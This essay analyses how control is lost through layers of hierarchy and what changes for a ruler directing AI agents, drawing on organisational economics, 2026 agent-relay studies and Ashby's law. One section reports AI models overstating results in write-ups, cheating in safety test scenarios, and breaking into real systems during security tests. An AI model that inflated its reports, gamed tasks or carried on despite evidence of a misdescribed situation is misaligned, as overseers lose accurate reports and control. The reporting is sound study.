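Explanations can't help with a wish the ruler has not yet formed. An agent might predict what he would say if asked, but he may never have considered the matter, and his answer could depend on who raised it and what else had happened that week. Garicano counts specifying the job and checking the result as part of the work of turning a messy need into a task for AI. The formula for span leaves out the time a ruler spends on this work because it includes only questions from below. A ruler who wants "order in the east" has to decide whether that means fewer riots or a more obedient governor before any agent can tell which cases are exceptions.

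## How control is lost through layers of hierarchy

In a large organization, a ruler's decision about what "order in the east" means has to pass down through several layers to reach whoever will act on it. Reports on the results come back up through the same layers, and each layer may change what it passes on. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1967) modeled how losses between layers limit how large an organization can usefully grow. According to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), Williamson started from a remark by another economist, Kenneth Boulding, that the leaders of large and authoritarian organizations are especially likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

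### Retold stories and distorted orders

Williamson drew on experiments that the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1920 and 1932. Bartlett had people pass descriptions and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites. The people in the chain were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. In a version with pictures, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting with an owl, and the last person drew a recognizable cat.

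These changes are probably systematic. *How memory biases affect information transmission*, a later mathematical analysis, notes that Bartlett's results suggested retelling shifts a message toward people's memory biases. If so, the mistakes in a long chain won't cancel out. For example, officials who all expect a good harvest will tend to shift a report in the same direction.

Retelling can be more accurate outside the laboratory. For *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, Schachter and Burdick (1955) planted a rumour and found no sign that people distorted it as it spread. Perhaps it stayed accurate because people who hear a rumour can ask about it again or hear it from someone else, which Bartlett's chains did not allow. A government hierarchy falls between these two cases, since a district officer can query an order with the provincial governor but can seldom ask the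 ruler.

The economist Anthony Downs (1964) argued in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* that officials distort the information they send up and the orders they pass down to suit themselves, their section or a policy they favour. These distortions often accumulate from layer to layer, until the people at the bottom may be doing things unrelated to what the people at the top want. Williamson quotes Downs's "Law of Diminishing Control", which holds that leaders have less control over an organization as it grows.

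Williamson thought control loss would occur even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' aims, though conflicting aims would make it worse. Each added layer means information is retold one more time. A leader who is already fully occupied also can't take in information about new parts of the organization without losing some detail about the old ones. For the same reason, the leader's orders become less detailed.

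Loyalty alone therefore doesn't prevent control loss. Downs thought that changing people's deepest goals was risky and expensive, and that organizations preferred to recruit people who already shared the organization's goals. Training AI agents to share the ruler's goals might be much cheaper, but it would remove only the distortion that comes from agents serving their own interests.

### The arithmetic of layers

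Williamson's model uses four quantities:

- N is the number of workers at the bottom, who do the productive work.
- s is the span of control, which is the same for every supervisor.
- n is the number of layers, counting both the person at the top and the workers.
- α is the compliance fraction, the share of a superior's intentions that one subordinate satisfies.

The second layer has s people, the third has s², and the bottom layer has N = s^(n−1). An order from the top crosses n − 1 links to get there. Since each link preserves a fraction α of what reached it, the share of the top's intentions that the workers carry out is

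cumulative control = α^(n−1)

The fractions multiply because a subordinate can't carry out a part of an order that never arrived.

Suppose a ruler has a million workers, every supervisor has a span of ten, and α is 0.9. Orders cross six links, and the workers carry out 0.9^6, or 53%, of what the ruler wanted. With spans of five, orders cross between eight and nine links and the share falls to about 40%. Wider spans mean fewer links, but a supervisor with 100 subordinates has less time for each, so α will probably fall. Widening the span from ten to 100 improves control only if α stays above 0.81.

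| Span | Links | α | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.9 | 73% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.81 | 53% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.7 | 34% |

One link with a low α can greatly reduce control. If five of six links have an α of 0.99 and the sixth has 0.5, the workers carry out only 48% of the top's intentions, less than if all six had 0.9. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, which simulated hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels using a version of Williamson's model, concluded that control has to be uniformly high where people depend on one another's work.

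### How many layers a firm should have

Williamson wanted to know when a firm should stop growing. In his model, each worker produces one unit of output if they carry out all the intentions of the person at the top, and proportionately less if they carry out only some. There are s^(n−1) workers, and each carries out a share α^(n−1) of those intentions, so total output is (αs)^(n−1). Each unit sells for P and requires r in materials and other non-wage costs.

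Workers earn a wage w0, and people in each layer earn β times as much as those in the layer below. Adding up the wages of every layer gives very nearly w0 × s^n / (s − β), so

profit = (P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w0 × s^n / (s − β)

Another layer multiplies the wage bill by about s but multiplies output by only αs. Sooner or later the extra wages outweigh the extra revenue. To find the best number of layers, treat n as if it could take any value, differentiate, and set the result to zero:

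(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) × ln(αs) = w0 × s^n × ln s / (s − β)

Dividing both sides by (P − r) × s^(n−1) × ln(αs) leaves cumulative control on the left:

α^(n−1) = [w0 / (P − r)] × [s / (s − β)] × [ln s / ln(αs)]

Taking logarithms then gives the best number of layers, n*:

n* = 1 + (1 / ln α) × [ln(w0 / (P − r)) + ln(s / (s − β)) + ln(ln s / ln(αs))]

Suppose a fully compliant worker brings in three times their wage, so that w0 / (P − r) is 1/3. Suppose also that each manager supervises ten people, and that people in each layer earn 1.5 times as much as those in the layer below.

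| α | Best number of layers | Share of the top's intentions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.7 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 94 | 39% |

Raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 almost removes the limit on size. A firm with 94 layers and spans of ten would need 10^93 workers, so it would run out of customers or staff long before control loss stopped its growth.

The last column hardly changes, because the firm uses any improvement in α to grow. As α approaches 1, the share carried out at the best size approaches 39%, which depends only on wages, prices and the span. An owner who cares only about profit will accept this, because workers who bring in three times their wage at full compliance still cover their wages when much of their effort is wasted.

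Real hierarchies have a whole number of layers, which makes the exact figures less reliable. *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2005) cites work showing that calculations which treat the number of layers as continuous can be inaccurate, particularly about how many layers there should be. In the example with an α of 0.9, a hierarchy with nine layers makes a profit, but adding a tenth would result in a loss.

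### Supervision and incentives

Williamson assumed a value for α without explaining where it came from. Calvo and Wellisz (*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, 1978) derived it from shirking. In their model, as Mookherjee sets it out, a supervisor divides his time equally among his subordinates and sometimes finds out how much one of them has worked. Workers are paid for the full week unless they are caught shirking, in which case they lose pay for the hours they didn't work.

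The result depends on whether workers know when someone is watching. If they do, they work only then, so each hour of work takes an hour of a supervisor's time. The supervisors also work only when watched, which takes just as much time from the layer above. The owner therefore has to spend as many hours watching as the workers spend working in total, however many layers are in between. This is an extreme form of the attention bottleneck, because the owner's hours limit how much work the whole firm can do.

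One supervisor can keep several people working by checking on them without warning. Suppose an owner watches ten workers, who each work 80% of the week. A full week's work would earn the firm $1,000, so each worker brings in $800 and is paid $600. The owner makes $2,000 a week, more than the $1,000 she would earn by doing the work herself.

Now she hires ten supervisors on the same terms. They also work 80% of the week, so each can watch eight workers as closely as she used to watch ten. The 80 workers bring in $64,000, the 90 employees cost $54,000, and her profit rises to $10,000. If she adds another layer in the same way, she has 640 workers and makes $74,000. She can keep adding layers indefinitely, and each one increases her profit.

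Mookherjee reports that this result holds in several more realistic versions of the model. For example, firms can still grow without limit if nobody can observe the supervisors directly and the owner must judge them by their workers' output. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that a 1981 article by Camacho and White refuted the theory mathematically, but Mookherjee's later survey outlines the proof, which follows from its assumptions.

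Their other objection, that control depends on steering people as well as on making them work hard, is better. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, workers already know what their work is, so no instructions have to pass down the hierarchy, where they could be garbled. Patacconi likewise treats lost information and shirking as separate kinds of control loss. Unannounced checks may stop shirking, but a worker who has misunderstood an order could still spend a full week working on the wrong thing.

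For AI agents, software could make such checks much less work, since it can read a log of everything an agent does. The argument still holds only if agents can't tell when someone is checking, or behave the same either way, and if supervisors are honest. Mookherjee describes a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole in which a worker bribes a supervisor to hide evidence that the job was easy. The owner has to reward the supervisor for reporting the truth and reduce the worker's bonus to leave less to gain from a bribe. In an example from another model Mookherjee describes, this kind of collusion does limit a firm's size.

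Better contracts can sometimes eliminate the loss from conflicting interests. *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006) gives conditions for this, including that the people involved don't mind risk and that the principal can monitor either the payments or the division of work between subordinates. These conditions concern people's incentives and don't address whether they have understood their orders.

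*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combines Williamson's model with Calvo and Wellisz's. In Calvo and Wellisz's model, a supervisor's effort matters only because it makes subordinates work. Qian also multiplied output by the effort of every layer of managers, so if five layers each make 90% of the possible effort, output falls to 59% of what the workers would otherwise produce. As the hierarchy grows without any improvement in technology, workers make less effort and earn less, while top managers work harder and earn more.

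Surveys disagree about whether Qian found a limit on firm size. Mookherjee says Qian's model has no limit if each person works either fully or not at all, but has one if nobody can be induced to make a full effort. He adds that Qian simply assumes the extra loss that causes this limit, and that it isn't clear why a supervisor's effort should affect output except through the people supervised. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, report that Qian's firms earn more as they grow, so loss of control can't limit their size.

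In their own model, Goubko and Mishin find that a firm's growth certainly has a limit if a manager's pay rises more than in proportion to the size of the manager's unit. If pay rises less than in proportion, there may be no limit. They cite studies in which doubling the size of a unit raises its manager's pay by only about 15% to 32%. On that evidence, management costs in their model may never stop a firm from growing.

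These models weaken Williamson's conclusion about firms whose main problem is lazy staff. They barely affect his argument about garbled messages, because they assume that everyone knows what those at the top want. For a ruler with tireless and loyal AI agents, garbled messages would matter more than laziness.

### Whether errors shrink or grow

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring can keep errors from building up as a message moves between layers. In their model, an organization can therefore grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because it implies that a copy can be more faithful than the original.

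An official who receives a garbled order and knows nothing else about it can't reconstruct what the ruler said, just as Bartlett's eighteenth artist couldn't have known to draw an owl without seeing the first picture. But officials often have other information. They may remember last year's order, notice that a figure is absurd, or ask for the original document.

Modern communications make it easier for a ruler to send the same text to every official or AI agent, so that nobody has to retell it. That would preserve the wording, but people can still misread formal texts, and somebody still has to work out what a general order means for a particular district. If each layer adds its own interpretation, the losses may accumulate even though everyone can read the original.

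Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think that control loss also grows over time. They simulated one superior and one subordinate, both capable and honest, who exchange orders, questions and reports. Each message gets slightly garbled. A superior with a slightly wrong picture of events asks slightly wrong questions and gets less useful answers, which make the picture and the next questions worse. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control collapsed suddenly and permanently. In the other two it stayed high, but eventually collapsed when they ran the simulation longer.

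This would be a problem for a ruler who expects an organization to keep running well after he sets it up. However, the collapse depends on how strongly bad questions damage the answers. In the researchers' first version, answers got worse in proportion to the questions, and control varied but never collapsed. They thought this proportional relationship was unrealistic, citing experiments in which people distorted messages more when the messages made less sense to them. They therefore raised the quality of the question to the power of 1.2, and control collapsed.

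The experiments support making the effect stronger but don't give the value 1.2. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn acknowledge that the model proves nothing by itself, and that nobody can directly refute the claim that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. They also accept that outside sources of information can delay the collapse. For example, the Dutch branch of Unilever encouraged its works councils, which represent employees, partly because the councils gave managers another view of what was going on.

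Their examples are more convincing than the simulation. In the 1980s one of them came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone. The UN had sent expensive foreign experts, but the local government didn't provide the transport it was supposed to. The experts ran out of desk work after a few months but were still there two or three years later. The UN's development agency controlled its spending strictly, so the budget was probably in order, but nobody at the top knew that the project was producing nothing.

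An organization can therefore control one thing well and another hardly at all, and a single value of α doesn't show this difference. Stalin's Politburo, for example, controlled the ministries' investment budgets but not what they built.

### Evidence from large firms

In *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002), Staffan Canbäck tested Williamson's broader theory on data from 784 of the largest US manufacturing firms. By then Williamson had identified four sources of bureaucratic failure: distorted communication, weak incentives for employees, managers insulated from the outside world, and the effects of specialization on the atmosphere at work. Canbäck found that these problems increased with a firm's size and reduced its growth and profitability.

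Economies of scale also raised large firms' profits, and dividing a firm into semi-independent divisions reduced the harm from bureaucratic problems. Because these advantages tend to offset the problems, Williamson did not expect a strong direct relation between size and performance. A large and profitable firm may still have serious control losses that its advantages outweigh.

The study is good evidence that bureaucratic problems get worse with size, but it doesn't test the formula α^(n−1). It compares different firms at one time rather than following the same firms as they add layers. Firms that had lost control completely might also have failed before entering the sample, although one of Canbäck's analyses adjusted for this.

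Canbäck also noted that no US business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. Walmart and Amazon now each employ more than a million people, so that number was not a fixed ceiling. With the wages, prices and spans from the earlier example, a firm whose best size was a million workers would have an α of about 0.87. This estimate is rough, because different wages or spans would change it and firms stop growing for many reasons besides control loss.

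### What changes for a ruler

The owner in Williamson's model cares how much useful work the firm does, and wasted work costs her only wages. A ruler might think the same way about building roads. With an α of 0.9 and spans of ten, each extra layer multiplies the work that matches the ruler's wishes by nine, even though that work becomes a smaller share of the total. But a ruler who wants the army or the police to follow orders cares about the share.

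Suppose the ruler insists that the workers carry out at least 90% of his intentions. With spans of ten, the largest possible workforce depends on α as follows.

| α | Links allowed | Largest workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.98 | 5 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 10 billion |

In the earlier example, a firm with an α of 0.9 could profitably grow to nine layers and 100 million workers, but the same α allows this ruler only ten agents. Small improvements in α raise that limit greatly. If AI agents could raise α from 0.95 to 0.99, the number of agents the ruler could direct would grow from the population of a village to more than the number of people alive.

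Disobedience may also do harm, not just waste effort. A soldier who carries out half of his orders may spend the rest of his time looting. Suppose each unit of work against the ruler's wishes does as much harm as a unit of obedient work does good. With an α of 0.9 and spans of ten, 53% of the work done by a million workers is good and 47% is harmful, so their net benefit equals that of about 63,000 perfectly obedient workers. Adding another layer would bring the workforce to ten million, but the harm would then exceed the good by the output of more than 430,000 obedient workers.

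A firm that maximizes profit gives up more control when labour is cheaper. If AI agents cost a tenth as much as the workers in the earlier example, so that w0 / (P − r) is 1/30, and α is 0.9, the most profitable firm has 31 layers instead of nine. Only about 4% of the top's intentions reach the bottom, but the agents are so cheap that the firm still makes money. A ruler who chose the number of layers in the same way would have a huge state whose lowest layers did little of what he intended.

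Cheap supervisors could also help a ruler keep control. Williamson extended his model by letting α fall as the span widens, using the formula α = e^(−ks²), where k sets how quickly it falls. If a span of ten gives an α of 0.9, a span of two gives more than 0.99. A ruler with a million workers could then keep about 92% of his intentions intact with spans of two, compared with 53% with spans of ten, but he would need twenty links and about as many supervisors as workers. That many human supervisors would be far too expensive, though AI supervisors might not be.

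The formula underestimates the loss in long chains, though, because it implies that little is lost when a supervisor has only one or two subordinates. In Bartlett's chains each person told only one other, and the message still changed. If retelling caused about half of the loss at a span of ten, and that amount stayed the same at any span, the best span would be about six, and only 58% of the ruler's intentions would reach the bottom. A span of six happens to match General Hamilton's upper figure, but attributing a different share of the loss to retelling would give a different span.

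A ruler also has more trouble than a firm's owner finding out how much control he has lost. Downs defined bureaus partly as organizations that don't sell most of their output in a market, so they can't use profit to judge their work. When an owner loses control of a firm, it eventually loses money, so she learns that something is wrong even if she doesn't know what. A ministry can spend its whole budget every year while doing little that the ruler wants.

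Rulers usually respond by creating another organization to watch the first one. Downs also stated this as a law, citing the US government's budget and accounting offices as examples. The new organization has its own layers and loses control through them too. Before a ruler relied on a chain of AI agents, a developer could measure its α by sending known orders down the chain and comparing what the last agent did with what the first one received.

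## What is lost when AI agents pass on orders and reports

In 2026 several researchers tried roughly this test, sending known messages through chains of AI agents and measuring how much of each message arrived. That amount is only an upper limit on α, because an agent can receive an order intact and still do something else. Capable agents lost almost nothing when they only had to copy a message, but much more when they had to draw conclusions or summarise what they had learned.

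### Copying a message

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) reports the closest equivalent of Bartlett's chains. A program wrote short work briefs, each with twelve made-up facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what was forbidden. Six agents rewrote each brief in turn, each seeing only the version before it. A strong model then answered twelve questions using only the last version, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

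Agents running DeepSeek-v4-flash, a capable model of 2026, kept at least 97.3% of the facts through six rewritings in each of five message formats. They kept every fact when they wrote in ordinary prose and were told to keep every name and number exactly. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made the messages 24% to 53% longer but barely changed what they kept. The people in Bartlett's chains preserved names and numbers far less reliably.

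A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept between 61% and 82% of the facts. The table shows four of the formats. The last column gives the average α over the five agents after the first.

| Format of the message | Facts left after one agent | Facts left after six | Average α after the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to be exact | 96% | 82% | 0.97 |
| JSON, a data format, with six fixed headings | 80% | 75% | 0.99 |
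| Lines of subject, relation and object | 82% | 61% | 0.94 |
| List of labels and values | 77% | 62% | 0.96 |

Williamson's model uses the same α for every link, which doesn't fit these results. With JSON, the small model lost a fifth of the facts when it first put the prose under the fixed headings, and few more after that. Zeng suggests having a strong model write the message in a fixed form once and letting cheap models pass it on, but did not test this.

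The chains also preserved mistakes. In 164 of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced one name with a wrong one after the third agent. The wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of those chains, depending on the format, about as often as the right name did when Zeng left it alone. The agents couldn't detect the error because nothing else in the brief implied the right name. If a ruler's order named the wrong village, a chain that copied accurately would pass that mistake on to everyone.

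Zeng told every agent to pass on the complete brief, and such instructions matter. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment in which 15 agents retold a text one after another. They ran each of 20 texts five times. The original prompt asked agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning drifted significantly faster, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between these chains and chains asked to be inaccurate.

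The study used gpt-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so the amount of drift is a poor guide to current agents. It also scored texts for overall similarity instead of counting facts. Still, the result is a reason not to apply Zeng's figures to agents that decide what to pass on.

### Passing on a conclusion

Chains can do far worse than this. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested agents on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Working alone, gpt-4.1-mini got 90.7% right. In a relay, where the last agent had to answer from what the others passed on, accuracy fell to 41.2% with two agents, 43.5% with three and 22.5% with five, compared with 25% for random guessing. Allowing for lucky guesses, a single handoff cut accuracy by about three quarters. With o4-mini, accuracy fell from 89.9% alone to 37.0% with three agents.

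Zeng attributes the difference to agents in such relays transforming the content instead of reissuing it, so they may drop a detail that the next agent needs. The format also made a large difference, with accuracy at 75.2% when three agents passed on probabilities for the answers. The collapse therefore shows how badly a poorly designed relay can perform, and a developer could avoid much of it by attaching the original question.

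Ao and colleagues also proved that a network of agents, however it is designed, can't decide better on average than one ideal decider who sees all the same information. Messages and summaries passed between agents can keep or lose information that came in from outside, but they can't add to it. More agents can improve on this limit only by bringing in something new, such as a test result or another document.

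The loss along a chain has a simple form if one measures it in bits of information. Let Y be the right answer, M0 what the first agent knows, and M1, M2 and so on the messages after each handoff. Under a logarithmic rule for scoring forecasts,

total loss = I(Y; M0 | M1) + I(Y; M1 | M2) + … + I(Y; M(L−1) | M(L))

Each term is the information about the right answer that one message contains and the next one lacks. Suppose the first agent knows the answer to a question with four equally likely options, which is two bits of information. If each handoff loses half a bit, then after four handoffs the last agent can only guess. But the terms can differ, and a handoff that keeps everything relevant loses nothing, so a long chain can lose less than a short one.

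The theorem assumes a decider who can take in any amount of information and use it perfectly. Rulers have staffs because they can't do this, so the theorem doesn't imply that a ruler should decide everything alone. Real AI models can't do it either, so several agents that each read one document carefully may do better than one agent that skims them all.

The common claim that a chain of five AI agents will lose 14% of a message is based on the assumption that each agent loses 3%. The 14% is calculated from Williamson's formula with an α of 0.97 (1 − 0.97^5 = 14.1%), not measured. Zeng's strong model lost at most 2.7% over six agents, nearly all of it at the first. At the first handoff, the relay of Ao and colleagues lost most of what it had.

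Errors could also compound until control collapses, as in the simulation by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give conditions that prevent this when an agent uses a series of tools. If the agent works with a limited amount of text at a time, its tools behave stably, and something verifies the results periodically, distortion grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Even then, a government that takes millions of steps could end up far from what the ruler wanted.

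### Passing on what an agent has learned

A governor who leaves a province has to pass on what he has learned about the place as well as his orders. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested AI agents on a similar problem, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and that one button starts a timed operation that the other button completes. A 300-character note by the game's designer was enough for agents to do well.

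Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered all of them with a chain of eight agents. Each agent in the chain played one round and left the next a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% (GPT-6 Astra) and 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did in its fourth round.

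Further tests showed where the loss came from. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores out of five on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| What the agent had from earlier rounds | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own memory, with no change of agent | 4.24 |

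Replacing the agent caused no loss as long as the new one got the full record. Cutting the record to 300 characters caused some loss, but most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. An agent that sees a lamp change may not know that the change matters, so it leaves it out of its note. Three rounds later, another agent sees something that would explain the change, but by then the first observation is missing from the notes.

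The contents of the notes fit this account. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases, but when a rule was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14%. Instructions to record evidence or keep a list of open questions helped little. Notes of 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that nobody understood yet.

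Even the two strongest models lost information when handing over games that took several rounds to understand, though they lost little in games they could work out at once. If governments are similar, better agents will hand over routine matters well but still lose what they are only beginning to understand. The early signs of a revolt might be lost this way, if one agent notices that soldiers have stopped collecting their pay and another notices, a month later, that villages are buying salt.

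### Doing without the chain

A ruler with AI agents can avoid many of these losses by not using a chain of command. Software can send every agent the exact text of an order, along with the ruler's reasons and his answers to earlier questions, which is more than a human official would have time to read.

Agents can also work from one shared record, as the successors who got the full record did in Liu's games. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues tested AI agents in the MIT Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which each firm orders stock from the next. The agents cut costs by up to 67% compared with human teams. Central data sharing was one of the methods the researchers studied for improving results.

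An agent can skip layers too, by opening the original document when a summary is unclear. In later experiments by Ao and colleagues, specialist agents each read one service record and sent a coordinator a very short report. The coordinator could ask for complete records before assigning the work. All 228 specialists reported correctly, and all 108 coordinator decisions were right. In the simpler set of tasks, coordinators asked for an average of 1 to 1.6 complete records, so they did not have to read them all. But each task had only four to eight parts, and the coordinators knew exactly what they were looking for.

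Agents can still misinterpret a message even if they all read the same text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that all work under one organization's control, as a ruler's would. It lists misread messages and false assumptions about what other agents know or intend among the main ways such systems fail. Loyal agents can make both mistakes. If a ruler orders his agents to secure a bridge, the army's agent may assume that the police agent has closed the road, while the police agent waits for the army to arrive.

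Limited context is harder to remove. An AI model can read only so much text at once, and this limit is called its context window. Liu's remedy of basing every summary on the full record works while the record fits in that window. In the experiment, the record covered at most eight short rounds of a game.

Suppose a government produces a billion pages a year, and one agent can condense a thousand pages to one. The first layer of agents reduces the billion pages to a million, the second to a thousand, and the third to a single page for the ruler. Agents could search the original pages whenever they had a question, which would help a lot, but they would have to suspect that there was something to find. The agent that read about the soldiers' pay would have to decide whether to mention it before anyone had connected it with the salt.

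### Reports on an agent's own work

An honest agent has little reason to change an order it passes down. But the reports it sends up often describe its own performance, and an agent that learned in training to produce work that looks successful may make its results sound better than they are.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method.

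Epoch AI could compare the write-ups with measured results, but a ruler reading that a province has become calmer would have no such measurement to check the report against. Overstatement can also grow as reports pass up through the layers. If each of five layers made a result sound 10% better, it would sound 61% better by the time it reached the ruler. The 61% is an illustration, like the 14%, but China's inflated harvest reports during the Great Leap Forward show how much damage such errors can do.

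Some agents also cheat at the task itself. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 with results from 25 test scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

At the same rates, a ruler whose agents did 100,000 tasks a day would face 800 cases of cheating a day with the best of these models and 62,800 with the worst. Agents might cheat less often in ordinary government work than in safety tests, or more often. The ruler could not look into even 800 cases a day himself, and an agent that cheats and then reports success misleads him about what his government has done.

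Agents can also receive false information from those who direct them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also broken into real companies' systems during tests.

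The instructions had arrived intact, but the description of the situation that came with them was wrong. The models saw evidence that the systems were real, discounted it and carried on. Anthropic judged this reckless and misaligned, though it found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases. Someone needed to be told, before the models went further, that the situation did not match the description, so it was not enough for the models to be honest about what they had done.

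Rulers also give orders based on false premises, sometimes because earlier reports misled them. If a ruler told his agents that a village was empty and ordered them to shell it, he would want them to stop if they saw smoke coming from the chimneys. Agents that assumed the village was empty because he said so would carry out the order but defeat its purpose.

### From short tests to running a state

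The relay experiments used short tasks with known answers, and they could understate or overstate how much a government would lose. Zeng's facts were independent, so one wrong name did not affect the rest. In a government, a false harvest figure would also distort the grain levy, the seed reserve and the army's rations, and Zeng accepts that errors in connected facts might spread. But the agents in Zeng's chains couldn't ask the sender what a message meant or check the original, and a ruler would probably let his agents do both.

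Liu does not claim that the losses would be the same size in real work. The comparisons within the experiment are a better guide, because each changed only one thing. The same model, with the same 300 characters, scored more than twice as high when it could use the full record. Officials' agents would probably gain something from the same change, whatever their overall rate of loss.

The scoring is the hardest part of these studies to apply to a ruler's orders. Zeng could count surviving facts because a program had written them, and Liu could grade notes because the designer knew the rules. An instruction to restore "order in the east" can be checked only against the ruler's own judgment.

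The ruler could judge a random sample of the agents' actions. If agents went against his wishes in 1% of their actions, he would have to judge about 1,000 to estimate that rate to within 0.6 percentage points. At ten minutes each, this would take 167 hours, or more than two and a half weeks of a chief executive's working time. He might have to repeat it whenever the developer replaced the model.

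## Ashby's law: whether one controller can match the complexity of a state

Even if every order arrived intact, a ruler might not be able to give enough different orders to deal with everything that happens in a country. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, studied this problem as part of cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states a thing can be in, so a light switch has a variety of two and a die has a variety of six. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as the distinct disturbances it has to counter.

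### The table game

Ashby derived the law from a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956). One player picks a disturbance, the other sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. Ashby's table had nine disturbances and three responses. For an example with twelve disturbances, suppose a river reaches a dam at a level of any whole number of feet from 3 to 14. The dam keeper can leave the level unchanged or lower it by one or two feet, and he wants the level below the dam to vary as little as possible. Here are the first six cases, with his best choices in bold.

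| River level | Lower by 0 | Lower by 1 | Lower by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | **3** | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | **3** | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | **3** |
| 6 | **6** | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | **6** | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | **6** |

He can turn the first three levels into 3 feet, the next three into 6, the next three into 9 and the last three into 12, which leaves four different outcomes. No plan can leave fewer, because a single response never turns two river levels into the same outcome. Three responses can therefore bring at most three levels to any one outcome, so twelve levels must lead to at least four outcomes.

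The argument assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. When that isn't true, a controller may need fewer responses. Ashby imagines a butler who doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. One drinks sherry or wine, another gin or brandy, and the third red wine, brandy or sherry. The butler needs only two bottles, because sherry suits two guests. If each response can bring up to k disturbances to the same outcome, the smallest possible number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. If k is two, the dam keeper might get down to two levels.

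Ashby also compared a tortoise with a fencer. The tortoise's shell protects it from bites and blows even if it doesn't know which is coming, but a fencer without armour must see each thrust and choose the right parry. Governments also have defences that work like the shell. A full granary, for example, protects a town against drought, locusts and late rain.

Variety can also be measured in bits, by taking its logarithm to base 2. Division then becomes subtraction, and *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the law with a term K for this kind of passive protection:

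variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses − K

For the dam, K is zero, and 3.58 bits minus 1.58 bits leaves 2 bits, or four outcomes.

Having enough settings is only a minimum requirement. A keeper with twelve settings would still fail if he couldn't see the river at night. Ashby showed that a regulator's capacity to receive and pass on information limits how much it can control. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day. Complete control would require ten million bits a day of both intelligence and orders, but his signallers bring him only 576,000 bits of intelligence a day, and he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders.

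Ashby argued that the same limit applies to dictators. By this measure, Hitler's control of Germany came to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly called it total. Ashby added that this claim would have to be tested in the future.

### One person's capacity in bits

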